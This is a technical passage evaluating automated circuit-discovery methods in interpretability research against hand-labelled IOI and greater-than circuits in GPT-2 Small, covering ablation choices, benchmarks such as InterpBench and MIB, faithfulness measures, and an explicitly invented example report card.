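The clearest evidence that the IOI circuit is missing parts is that the 63 additions also help under a different ablation. Zhang and colleagues found them with mean ablation, but under resample ablation they still raised agreement on errors from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on correct answers from 91.4% to 97.7%. Additions that only compensated for a quirk of mean ablation would be unlikely to improve both. The circuit therefore lacks real inputs to its S-Inhibition Heads and Name Movers, and Variengien's results suggest that it also lacks paths through the MLPs.

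Most of the surplus is in the edge labels, and much of it probably arose when Conmy and colleagues turned the published diagrams into edges. At least 26 edges in auto_circuit's version of the greater-than labels involve MLPs 4 to 7, which are not in the published circuit. So being able to remove half of the greater-than edges doesn't mean that half of the published circuit is wrong. In IOI, some edges to the Backup Name Movers may also look unnecessary only because the ordinary Name Movers are still working.

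Other faults come from the measurement. The score for the same circuit depends on whether percentages or logit differences are averaged, and on how many ABC prompts are used to compute a mean. The circuit appears to have an advantage on DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts because the evaluation switches off heads at the tokens where they would have detected the second repetition. The failure on independence may also be partly an artefact of the measurement, at least for the greater-than task, where the start year affects the score of any version of the model.

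The median of over 100% in the edge test is harder to classify. If the omitted connections suppress the right answer in the intact model, the circuit should include them. But if they do so only because the ablation has disturbed the heads around them, the excess is an artefact. Restoring those connections in small groups, with both mean and resample ablation, would help distinguish these explanations.

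## Whether agreement with the labels shows that the right circuit was found

The labelled circuits leave out parts of the computation and include edges that seem to have no effect, but they could still be the best reference available. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the IOI circuit the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model.

### The case for the labels

Most later studies patch one component at a time and keep those with the largest effects. Defenders of the labels point out that Wang and colleagues, in their IOI study, also removed heads in groups, which is how they found the Backup Name Movers. The labels can therefore include heads that a ranking of single heads would miss, so researchers can use them to find where such a ranking goes wrong. Wang and colleagues also designed their ABC prompts to reveal how the model detects a repeated name, and without such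 prompts the Induction Heads would hardly have shown up.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues later measured how much each head's effect depends on the rest of the model. Heads that the IOI team had put in the same class mostly gave results with the same sign, which was negative for the Name Movers and positive for the Previous Token, Duplicate Token, Induction and S-Inhibition Heads. The IOI team hadn't used this measure to define the classes, so the agreement is evidence that the classes reflect something in the model.

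The labels also include each head's function. A high pruning score for head 2.2 doesn't show that the head attends to the previous token. The IOI team's description led to predictions that could have failed, such as how head 2.2 would behave on random text and which added sentences would mislead the model. The team also published its list of heads before ACDC existed, so nobody could have fitted the list to ACDC's results.

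This defence is good, but it covers some labels better than others. Removing heads in groups identified eight of the 26 heads, and patching one head at a time identified the other 18. Conmy and colleagues drew up the edge labels later, while they were developing ACDC. The defence also doesn't extend to greater-than, where the seven heads all do roughly the same job and nobody knows how the MLPs compare the numbers. The scoring leaves out the heads' roles, the most informative part of the IOI work, because an AUC uses only a yes-or-no label for each edge.

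### Circuits that depend on the ablation

A circuit is correct only for a particular ablation. Miller and colleagues show this with a compiled transformer, whose algorithm is known. At each position in a list of letters, the model outputs the proportion of letters so far that are x. For the list y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

The model has two layers with one head each, and only four nodes matter: the input, the first MLP, the second head and the output. Presumably the MLP marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and the head averages the marks up to the current position.

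The head also has an edge directly from the input. It uses only one thing from this edge, the encoding of each letter's position, presumably to work out which letters to average. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on how one removes it:

- Zero ablation erases the position encoding, so the head loses information it needs. The edge belongs to the circuit.
- Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with its value on another list, such as z, w, w, y, x. The fourth letter is different, but it is still in fourth place, so the position encoding stays the same and so does the output. The edge doesn't belong to the circuit.

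Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in their labels but searched with resample ablation. The methods therefore lost marks for leaving out an edge whose removal changed nothing. When Miller and colleagues took the edge out of the labels, ACDC, SP and HISP all recovered the circuit perfectly. (They used their edge versions of SP and HISP, and didn't test EAP.)

In the 2023 results, ACDC did better with zero ablation in the compiled models but better with resample ablation in GPT-2 Small, probably because those ablations fitted the way the labels were made. The labels for the compiled models came from the programs, which include the handling of positions, while the labels for GPT-2 Small came mainly from experiments that patched in values from other prompts. If this inference is right, some of the "wrong" edges ACDC returned for IOI with zero ablation are part of the computation the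 model uses for the task, but the IOI team had deliberately held that part constant. Miller and colleagues similarly say that zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation suits someone who only wants to know how the model chooses the name.

The objection weakens the main results less. The greater-than team patched in values from corrupted prompts at every token, as ACDC does with resample ablation. The IOI team found most of its heads by patching in values from single ABC prompts. It used averages when it removed groups of heads and when it tested the finished circuit, but these were also averages over ABC prompts. With resample ablation and ABC prompts, the methods therefore measure much the same thing as the experiments behind the labels, apart from the token positions.

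Mean ablation and resampling can still give very different results. Miller and colleagues also studied a task in which a larger model, Pythia 2.8B, picks an athlete's sport from three options. Mean-ablating everything gave an accuracy of about 33%, which is chance level. Resampling everything gave 0%, because the corrupted prompt always had an athlete from a different sport, and the model answered for that athlete. ABC prompts avoid this problem because they don't favour either of the two names. But a method tested with other corrupted prompts may be solving a slightly different task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, for example, replaces only the second "John" with a third name, so both original names remain in the corrupted prompt.

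The perfect scores on the compiled model also don't show what matching the ablation would achieve in GPT-2 Small. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. The effects of different components therefore mostly add up, which makes the circuit unusually easy to find.

### Several circuits for the same task

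Scoring against one set of labels also assumes that there is one circuit to find. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, set out to show that this assumption is false. They used DiscoGP, a method that learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. It looks for circuits that can do the task when every other edge is set to zero, which they call sheaves. After finding one, they ran the search again and penalised it for choosing the same edges:

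loss = fidelity + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × completeness + λ₃ × overlap.

The overlap term adds up the probabilities of keeping each edge of the first circuit and divides the sum by the number of edges in the model. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, this produced two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

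Accuracy here is how often the right name scores above the other name in the sentence. The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance and conclude that two largely distinct mechanisms can each perform the task.

Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. A and B share 96, about twice as many, despite the penalty. The last row of the table is a bigger problem for their conclusion. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges and about 30,000 others. If B were an independent mechanism, the model should still be able to do the task, but it does slightly worse than a coin toss. Either B depends on the 96 shared edges, or it works only when most of the model is switched off. The intact model could not simply use B in place of A in either case.

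The same team then found 20 circuits for IOI. They had 929 edges each on average and gave the right name 99.6% of the time, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. Those 11 edges gave the right name more than 90% of the time on their own, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The shared edges therefore look a lot like a common core, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence that the circuits don't converge on one.

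### Three edges that count names

From those 11 edges, Chen and colleagues got down to three, which still chose the right name 86.7% of the time:

input → MLP 0 → value input of head 10.7 → output.

This is surprising, because 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the score of "Mary" in the intact model. The missing edges may explain this. With no input to its queries and keys, the head has no way to distinguish tokens, so it should attend to all of them equally. It still lowers the scores of the words it attends to. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" only once, it lowers the score of "John" more, which leaves "Mary" with the higher score.

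If this inference is right, the three-edge circuit just penalises the more frequent name, so it should do no better than chance on sentences that mention each name twice. This would be easy to check. The full model completes most such sentences correctly, so it must do more than penalise the more frequent name.

All three edges are also in the reference labels for IOI, because Conmy and colleagues included every connection between the MLPs and the labelled heads. The circuit would therefore have a false-positive rate of zero even though it uses head 10.7 in a way the IOI team never described, so a rate of zero doesn't show that a method found the labelled mechanism.

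Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, though removing any two cut it to about 31%. When they banned all three from the search, DiscoGP couldn't find a good circuit for IOI as a whole, but with the same ban it found one for each half of the task when they split it by which name comes first.

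### Whether different edges mean different mechanisms

Much of the variety probably arises because the test is easy to pass. Chen and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning on IOI several times from different random starting points. When they trained it only to choose the right answer, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When they trained it to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 34%. They suggest that the second objective makes the circuits look stable by keeping edges unrelated to the task. But the overlap may also be higher because fewer circuits can pass a stricter test, in which case the extra agreement is informative.

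ACDC's circuits vary even though it already uses the stricter objective. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC with a threshold of 0.00398 and changed only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The IOI circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges were in all of them. So about half of a typical circuit depended on this arbitrary order, which can raise or lower the score against the labels. EAP's circuits also changed when the prompts used different names, and they changed more at larger values of k.

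They explain this variety with a mathematical argument. Near the output, many edges contribute to the right name's lead, and different selections of edges can add up to nearly the same lead. Suppose six edges each add 1 to Mary's lead, and a circuit counts as successful if the lead is at least 3. Any three of the six edges are enough, which gives 20 successful three-edge circuits, some of which have no edges in common. But each of these circuits is part of a single computation that uses all six edges, so the argument shows that many small circuits can pass the test, not that the model has many mechanisms.

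Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the circuits ACDC found for their copying task do different things. The task used groups of tokens that differed in how common they were. In the largest of the five Pythia models, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs with the same group. Yet across the five models, a circuit from one run worked almost exactly as well on another run's data as on its own.

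They also looked at edges that ACDC selected for only one group of tokens. If these edges were specialised, adding them to the edges shared by all groups should mainly help with that group. The added edges helped with the other groups 81 to 97% as much, depending on the model. In another experiment, they replaced the model's internal state on one prompt with its state on a prompt from another group. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, nearly the same rate as when both prompts came from the same group.

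A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests can detect different mechanisms when they exist. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt meant copying an answer from the prompt, and the other meant recalling an answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the ten models had learned both rules and used different components for each. In those six models, the results were:

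| | Same rule, different runs | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 79% | 21% |
| Accuracy on the other data | 99.9% | 58% |

Edges specific to one rule also did not help with the other. Circuits for different mechanisms therefore fail to transfer, while circuits for the same mechanism can transfer well even when they share few edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found similarly broad transfer on a subject-verb agreement task.

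Neither task is IOI and none of these models is GPT-2 Small, so this doesn't settle whether circuits A and B use the same mechanism. It does show that an overlap of 4.1% can't settle it either. (The two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions about mechanisms, although Jingcheng Niu is an author of both.)

Non-uniqueness is less of a problem for labels meant to include everything. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* points out that many circuits may reproduce a model's behaviour equally well, but one that is also complete should be relatively unique. The IOI team was aiming for completeness when it included the Backup Name Movers and the heads that work against the right answer. A method that returns only one sufficient route has therefore found less than the team was looking for, even if nothing it returned is wrong. Chen and colleagues also call their circuits complete, but they mean that the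 rest of the model can't do the task alone. A circuit can meet that definition without containing every route.

### When overlap predicts faithfulness

A circuit can match the labels well and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that EAP and EAP-IG both recovered many of the labelled IOI nodes, but their circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, where the full model scores 1. This corresponds to a logit difference of about 2.3, compared with 3.8 for the full model. Circuits built from true patching effects quickly passed 0.8 faithfulness.

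The overlap and faithfulness tests are less comparable than they seem. The overlap test used the top 1 to 200 edges, while the faithfulness test built circuits backwards from the output and allowed up to 2,000 edges. The overlap test for IOI also left out the MLPs, because the hand-made circuit doesn't include them. A circuit with the wrong MLP edges could therefore score well on overlap and badly on faithfulness. On greater-than, where the labels include MLPs, EAP-IG scored higher than EAP on both measures, with a faithfulness advantage of about 0.1 for small circuits.

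The paper's larger experiment compares circuits for different tasks with each other, not with hand-made labels. It covers nine tasks, including IOI, greater-than and two variants of greater-than, one about prices and one about number sequences. For each task, the researchers took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They measured how much each pair of circuits overlapped, then ran each circuit on the other's task.

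Overlap predicted faithfulness fairly well across all pairs, with a correlation of 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. But most of that comes from the extremes. Circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks, and nearly identical ones succeed. In between, overlap predicts little:

| Circuit | Run on | Node overlap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category ("diamonds, and other") | Naming a capital's country | 0.58 | 0.61 |
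| Naming a capital's country | Naming a category | 0.58 | 0.2 |
| Greater-than with prices | Greater-than with sequences | 0.64 | High |
| Greater-than with sequences | Greater-than with prices | 0.64 | High |

The first two rows show why no formula based on overlap alone could predict faithfulness, since overlap is the same in both directions but faithfulness depends on which circuit one runs. The category circuit is much larger, so it is more likely to contain what the other task needs.

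It also matters which edges two circuits share. The edge from the input to MLP 0, which EAP ranked too low for subject-verb agreement, is often crucial. A circuit could match 99 of 100 labelled edges and still be useless without that edge. An AUC doesn't reflect this because it weights every labelled edge equally. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* suggests a measure that weights edges by importance, but researchers would have to publish a score for each edge in their circuits.

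Most published scores on IOI and greater-than are in the middle range. When ACDC finds 26% of the greater-than edges, or CircuitKIT finds nine of 15 IOI heads, the overlap alone gives little idea of how well the circuit works.

A circuit can score well on faithfulness while leaving out the parts that work against the right answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* suggests this may have happened with one of its most faithful circuits, which did better on the category task than circuits based on true patching effects. Comparing a circuit with labels that include such parts can reveal the omission. The paper says overlap with the labels could in principle measure completeness, but doesn't recommend using it this way, on the grounds that hand-made circuits aren't reliable enough.

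### Labels and methods with a common origin

Agreement between the labels and the discovery methods would be stronger evidence if the two were independent. Miller and colleagues describe ACDC as extending and automating the path patching that the IOI team used to find most of its heads, and EAP estimates the same kind of effect from gradients. Some of the same people also worked on both the labels and the methods. Arthur Conmy co-wrote the IOI, ACDC and EAP papers, and Alexandre Variengien co-wrote the IOI and greater-than papers.

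Shared authorship is no reason to suspect the results. Conmy helped to publish the finding that EAP beats ACDC, which he co-developed, and Michael Hanna is the first author of both the greater-than paper and *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which warns that hand-made circuits may be unreliable. A more serious concern is that the labels and methods may share blind spots. If patching one component at a time from ABC prompts misses something, a person and a program that both rely on it will probably miss the same thing, and the score will count the omission as correct. Label scores therefore probably favour methods based on patching, but this is an inference, and nobody seems to know how large the effect is.

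Some evidence suggests that the labels and the discovery methods are independent. HISP and subnetwork probing came from researchers who did not work on the IOI circuit, and with the main settings their IOI scores weren't far below ACDC's. However, Conmy and colleagues had adapted both methods to use the same corrupted prompts, which weakens this evidence. The Backup Name Movers are a better sign of independence. The IOI team found them by removing a whole group of heads, which ACDC doesn't do, so the methods can miss these heads even though the team found them.

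The most independent support for the labels comes from tests that involve no patching, such as the attention patterns of the Previous Token and Induction Heads on random text. A method that finds these heads agrees with evidence from both patching and these other tests. Agreement on many of the MLP edges shows less, because the IOI team never tested those edges individually and their labels reflect only a choice about how to complete the circuit diagram.

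### What a high or low score supports

A high score with ABC prompts and resample ablation shows that a method can find many of the parts that researchers identified by hand. This would almost never happen by chance, and it is a good reason to try the method on a task that nobody has labelled. A high score counts for more if the method doesn't rely on patching. But even the three-edge circuit consists entirely of labelled edges, and a high score doesn't show that the circuit a method finds is the only one, that it includes everything the model uses, or that its parts work together as the IOI team described.

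A low score shows that the circuit and the labels differ, but not which is wrong. If the method used zero ablation, or different corrupted prompts from those used to make the labels, its circuit may be correct for that setup. If the prompts and ablation match and the circuit still reproduces the model's behaviour closely, the method may have kept one of several routes or left out some surplus edges that the labels include. If the circuit can't do the task either, the method has failed, but a faithfulness test would show this without labels. The labels can still help show what is missing. For example, the circuit may include the Name Movers but none of the heads that stop them from attending to the wrong name.

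## How to evaluate a new method with these labels and what to check beside them

Researchers can catch most scoring mistakes before publishing if they work through the steps in the right order. The set-up comes first, because an error there affects every later number.

### Match the set-up to the labels

The first step is to count the labelled edges. Conmy and colleagues label 1,041 edges for IOI, while *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 963. The other 78 are probably the extra edges that the ACDC software seems to count inside the heads. Either set works with its own graph, but if someone combines the labels from one with the graph from the other, some labelled edges won't exist in the graph and no method can find them. An evaluator can check for this by submitting the labels themselves as if they were a method's circuit. A true-positive rate below 100%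 means the graphs don't match.

A method that treats each token position separately needs either labels with positions, such as auto_circuit's for IOI, or a rule for merging positions. Keeping an edge if it scores highly at any position is safer than summing its scores across positions, because effects at different tokens can cancel out. An edge that ranks near the top at one token but disappears from the merged list is a sign of this cancellation.

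For IOI, the corrupted prompts should be ABC prompts, and the original prompts should come from all 15 templates. Corrupted prompts that still repeat a name in the same place cause a method to miss all four Induction Heads together, which is a recognisable pattern.

The evaluation should use resample ablation, which is closest to the experiments behind the labels. If a method run with zero ablation returns many unlabelled heads, and patching those heads from an ABC prompt has no effect, the zero ablation is the likely cause.

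### Choose the settings on other tasks

Researchers who tune a method on IOI and then report its AUC on the same task overstate how well it would do on a new one. A reviewer should be suspicious if a paper reports only one setting, or if the score falls steeply after a small change to the settings, as ACDC's did on IOI when only the metric changed.

Tuning on one task isn't enough, because even Docstring, an obvious choice, barely distinguished between ACDC's two metrics. Geng and colleagues also use a published eight-head circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to predict the letters of acronyms. They use 100 prompts for each search, a different 100 to score the circuits and another 100 for the final test.

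### Look at small circuits and at each class of head

A high AUC can come from circuits that are too large to interpret, or from edges to MLPs that the IOI team never tested individually. An evaluator can rule this out by choosing two or three small sizes in advance, such as 100, 300 and 1,000 edges, and reporting precision and the true-positive rate at each. The evaluator should also report separate figures for the 124 labelled edges between heads. If the AUC is high but few of the returned edges between heads are labelled, the method has found the right components but not their connections.

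A single total for the heads also doesn't show which types of head a method missed. Missing the Negative Name Movers suggests that the method searches for components that maximise logit difference, and missing the Backup Name Movers suggests that it ablates one component at a time.

These figures should cover several runs. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and the edge version of subnetwork probing (edge SP) 30 times each on IOI, with different random seeds, and no method returned the same circuit twice.

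### Run the labelled circuit as well

The next step is to run the found circuit and the labelled one with the same prompts, ablation and number of edges. Geng and colleagues did this with resample ablation. For IOI, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For greater-than, they measured how often it chose a number above the start year. The automated methods' results are averages over their 30 circuits:

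| Circuit | IOI, 963 edges | Greater-than, 235 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| EAP | 90.5% | 95.8% |
| EAP-IG | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| ACDC | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Edge SP | 85.6% | 99.8% |

Without the first row, someone might blame a method for a weakness that the labelled circuit shares. If the method's circuit and the labelled circuit both do badly, the problem is probably in the prompts or the ablation.

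Running a circuit also reveals when it overlaps well with the labels but doesn't work. Geng and colleagues replaced a random 20% of the labelled IOI edges with unlabelled ones. The resulting circuits had a precision and a true-positive rate of 80%, which would be excellent for an automated method. But the circuits gave the same answer as the model on only 66% of prompts, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two names.

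### Investigate unlabelled heads before counting them as errors

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) patched GPT-2 Small's heads one at a time on 10,000 IOI prompts. Patching a labelled head led to a wrong answer on 2.8% of prompts on average, compared with 0.9% for an unlabelled head, but some unlabelled heads had larger effects than some labelled ones. Patching MLP 0, which the IOI team left out of its circuit, led to a wrong answer on 99.9% of prompts.

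A method that finds a component missing from the labels may be right. One can test this by deleting the component from the found circuit to see whether faithfulness falls, and by checking whether the method finds it again in other runs and on other templates. If deleting such components consistently lowers faithfulness, the labels are probably incomplete. It is best to report precision both before and after counting these components as correct. The same corrections should apply to every method in the comparison, because otherwise the new method benefits from scrutiny that the others didn't receive.

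### Models with a known circuit

One further check that doesn't depend on human labels is to run the method on a model whose circuit is known. Compiled transformers have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, so they are very unlike trained models. Gupta and colleagues instead built their InterpBench collection by training small transformers to implement a chosen circuit.

They start with a high-level model, usually a compiled program, and assign each of its steps to a head or MLP in the new transformer. Training uses pairs of inputs, called the base and the source, and reduces three kinds of error:

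1. Choose a step of the circuit and replace its value, in both models, with its value on the source input. The transformer should give the same output as the high-level model.
2. Choose a head or MLP with no assigned step and replace its output with its output on the source input. The transformer should still give the right answer for the base input.
3. Run the transformer on the base input without any replacement. It should give the right answer.

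An earlier technique, interchange intervention training, lacked the second of these. Gupta and colleagues found that it often produced transformers in which unassigned components also affected the answer, so the intended circuit wasn't the whole circuit. When they added the missing part, these components had almost no effect. The weights also look realistic. For one task, the KL divergence between their distribution and that of an ordinarily trained model's weights was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled version.

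InterpBench has 86 models. One of them performs IOI with a simplified circuit of three steps: a Duplicate Token Head finds the repeated name, an S-Inhibition Head passes on its position, and a Name Mover raises the scores of all the other names. Gupta and colleagues compared the discovery methods on 16 of the models that came from compiled programs, not on the IOI model. They scored edges by AUC:

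| ACDC compared with | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Edge SP | 54% | 0.03 |
| Node SP | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |

The chances compare ACDC's score on one randomly chosen model with the other method's score on another. By this measure, ACDC, EAP-IG and edge SP perform similarly, although Gupta and colleagues describe ACDC as substantially better than edge SP. Plain EAP performs much worse, even though it matched the GPT-2 Small labels better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

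Gupta and colleagues suggest that EAP struggles because the gradients in these models are very small, perhaps because training continued until the models made no errors. Their choice of metric may have made this worse. On most tasks they used cross-entropy loss, which is close to its minimum when a model is confident and always right, so EAP would have nearly the same problem as it has with KL divergence.

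The benchmark's paper calls it a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models won't work on large ones. EAP's results make this doubtful, since some failures may come from how the models were trained.

A good score also leaves a lot untested. Each model performs only one task and has little redundancy. In the IOI model, patching the median circuit component led to a wrong answer on 99% of inputs, while the median for labelled heads in GPT-2 Small was 1.4%. A method that can't handle backup heads could still score well. Training also assigned steps to whole heads, so you can't use the models to test whether a method separates queries, keys and values correctly. Some unassigned components matter under zero ablation, so resample ablation is the safer choice.

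### Faithfulness across circuit sizes

The other check without human labels is to measure how well circuits of many sizes reproduce the model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (2025) introduced, includes IOI in GPT-2 Small and three larger models, but not greater-than. Its faithfulness score is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The ablation uses values from a corrupted prompt that has a right answer of its own, so m(∅) is normally negative. With made-up values of 4 for the full model, −4 for the ablated one and 2 for the circuit, f is 6/8, or 0.75. The plain ratio of the logit differences would be 0.5, so the two kinds of percentage aren't comparable. ABC prompts have no right answer, so a circuit found with the benchmark's prompts also isn't a fair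 match for the IOI labels.

Each method supplies circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, and two measures summarise the resulting curve:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, and it rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best, and it rewards circuits that match the model.

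Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition on this benchmark. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, on a private test set with new names and objects, they include:

| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | Not given |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| EAP with corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 |
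| Stable-edge selection | 0.02 | 1.89 |
| Isolating Path Effects | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 |

The hybrid ensemble by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, had the highest CPR. It averages the edge scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning run that starts from EAP-IG's scores. Stable-edge selection, by Nikankin and colleagues, was especially strong on CMD across tasks. It discards edges whose scores change sign between samples of prompts, then controls how many of the remaining edges help produce the right answer. Isolating Path Effects scores whole routes from input to output. It did well here, but its CMD in the larger model Qwen-2.5 was 0.57, not far from the random score of 0.72. These methods led in November 2025, and the leaderboard stayed open to new entries.

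The second and third rows of the table show that EAP does much worse when the ablation in its search doesn't match the one in the benchmark's test. The benchmark tests every circuit with corrupted prompts, so searching with averages creates a mismatch.

The hybrid ensemble's two scores can't come from the same circuits, because a curve with an average height of 2.43 is far from 1. Presumably the researchers ranked edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. A reviewer should therefore check that a paper doesn't attribute both scores to the same circuit.

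CMD also depends little on how well small circuits perform. The random score of 0.75 is what you would get if faithfulness stayed at zero up to half of the edges and then rose in a straight line to 1 for the full model. If the benchmark does calculate the area this way, circuits with up to 5% of the edges make up only a twentieth of the curve's width. A method whose circuits failed completely at 1% of the edges (about 325) but matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards would then have a CMD of about 0.015. That is as good as the best in the table, so it is worth asking for the whole curve.

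*MIB* points out that the upper and lower bounds of faithfulness are unclear. The benchmark therefore includes an InterpBench model trained on IOI, whose circuit edges are known, so methods can be scored by AUC. With corrupted prompts, EAP scored 0.73 on this model and the two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81, although all three had the same CMD of 0.03 in GPT-2 Small.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

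Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits with the same number of edges. They gave each circuit two scores:

- F is the KL divergence from the full model with the sign reversed, so higher is better. They measured it with resample, mean and zero ablation.
- Q is the answer score from the earlier comparison with the labelled circuits. They measured it on different prompts and always with resample ablation.

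They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher F has the lower Q. To test the score without any discovery method, they made 180 variants of the labelled IOI circuit by swapping between one edge and 75% of the edges for unlabelled ones. They then compared the circuits that each automated method had found. The shares of misranked IOI pairs were:

| Pairs of circuits | Resample | Mean | Zero |
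|---|---|---|---|
| Edited versions of the labelled circuit | 6% | 25% | 20% |
| EAP | 27% | 44% | 50% |
| EAP-IG | 28% | 62% | 48% |
| ACDC | 24% | 23% | 43% |
| Edge SP | 9% | 15% | 43% |

Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs, or slightly fewer because of ties. For greater-than, the edited circuits had rates of 4%, 6% and 53%. With mean ablation, all 30 ACDC circuits and 29 of the 30 EAP circuits for IOI scored higher than the labelled circuit, even though all 59 agreed with the model less often than the labelled circuit did. With resample ablation, none of them scored higher than the labelled circuit.

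The InterpBench IOI model has a known circuit, which would have made it a useful test, but Geng and colleagues left it out because they couldn't confirm that their edge version of the circuit behaved like the original. For edited circuits in ten other InterpBench models, the rate with resample ablation ranged from 0.7% to 16.3%.

Many of the circuit pairs misranked with resample ablation have nearly equal Q. Q is calculated from 300 runs, using 100 prompts with three replacement prompts each. Among the automated methods' circuits on the four human-labelled tasks, the median gap in misranked pairs was 0.67 percentage points, or two runs out of 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a gap of at least five points. A different sample of prompts could easily reverse the smallest gaps.

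The gaps are larger with zero ablation, averaging 15 points for the edited IOI circuits. But we should expect some disagreement in that comparison, because the study uses the results of one ablation to judge another.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion", which means that ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs to the parts that remain. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals, which reversed the ranking in 96 cases, including on new prompts. This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. Testing how often the same search reverses a correct ranking would make the evidence more convincing.

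Someone choosing between two circuits should report both how often each gives the same answer as the full model and its KL divergence, and should treat a small difference in either measure as a tie.

### A report card for an invented method

Suppose a new method called Sieve produces these results on IOI. All the results in the table are invented, including those for the labelled circuit and ACDC.

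| Check | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Set-up | ABC prompts from 15 templates, resample ablation; the labels find 100% of themselves |
| Settings | Chosen on docstring and acronyms |
| Edge AUC | 0.91 |
| Circuit of 300 edges | 210 labelled (70% precision, 22% of the 963 labelled edges) |
| Edges between heads | 24 of 60 labelled (40% precision) |
| Previous Token, Duplicate Token and Induction Heads found | 0 of 2, 2 of 3, 3 of 4 |
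| S-Inhibition Heads and Name Movers found | 4 of 4, 3 of 3 |
| Negative and Backup Name Movers found | 2 of 2, 2 of 8 |
| Unlabelled heads | 5, of which 2 return in 18 of 20 runs and improve the circuit |
| Share of the logit difference at 963 edges | Sieve 88%, labelled circuit 78% |
| Agreement with the model on 100 prompts | Sieve 97%, labelled circuit 99% |
| 16 InterpBench models | Median edge AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.93 for ACDC |
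| MIB, IOI in GPT-2 Small | CMD of 0.02, but faithfulness of only 0.60 at 1% of the edges |

Sieve finds 16 of the 26 labelled heads, including all the S-Inhibition Heads and ordinary Name Movers, but it often connects heads in ways the labels don't include. It returns 21 heads in total, so its precision for heads is 76% if only labelled heads count as correct, and 86% if the two unlabelled heads that keep appearing also count.

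Sieve's circuit keeps more of the logit difference than the labelled circuit but matches the model on two fewer prompts, so there is no good reason to call either circuit better. Because faithfulness is low at 1% of the edges, the CMD of 0.02 also shouldn't be the main result.

The absence of both Previous Token Heads needs an explanation, because the Induction Heads depend on them. The researchers could look for these heads in Sieve's larger circuits and patch their edges to the keys of heads 5.5 and 6.9. If patching those edges has a clear effect but Sieve ranks them low, Sieve has missed a real part of the circuit.
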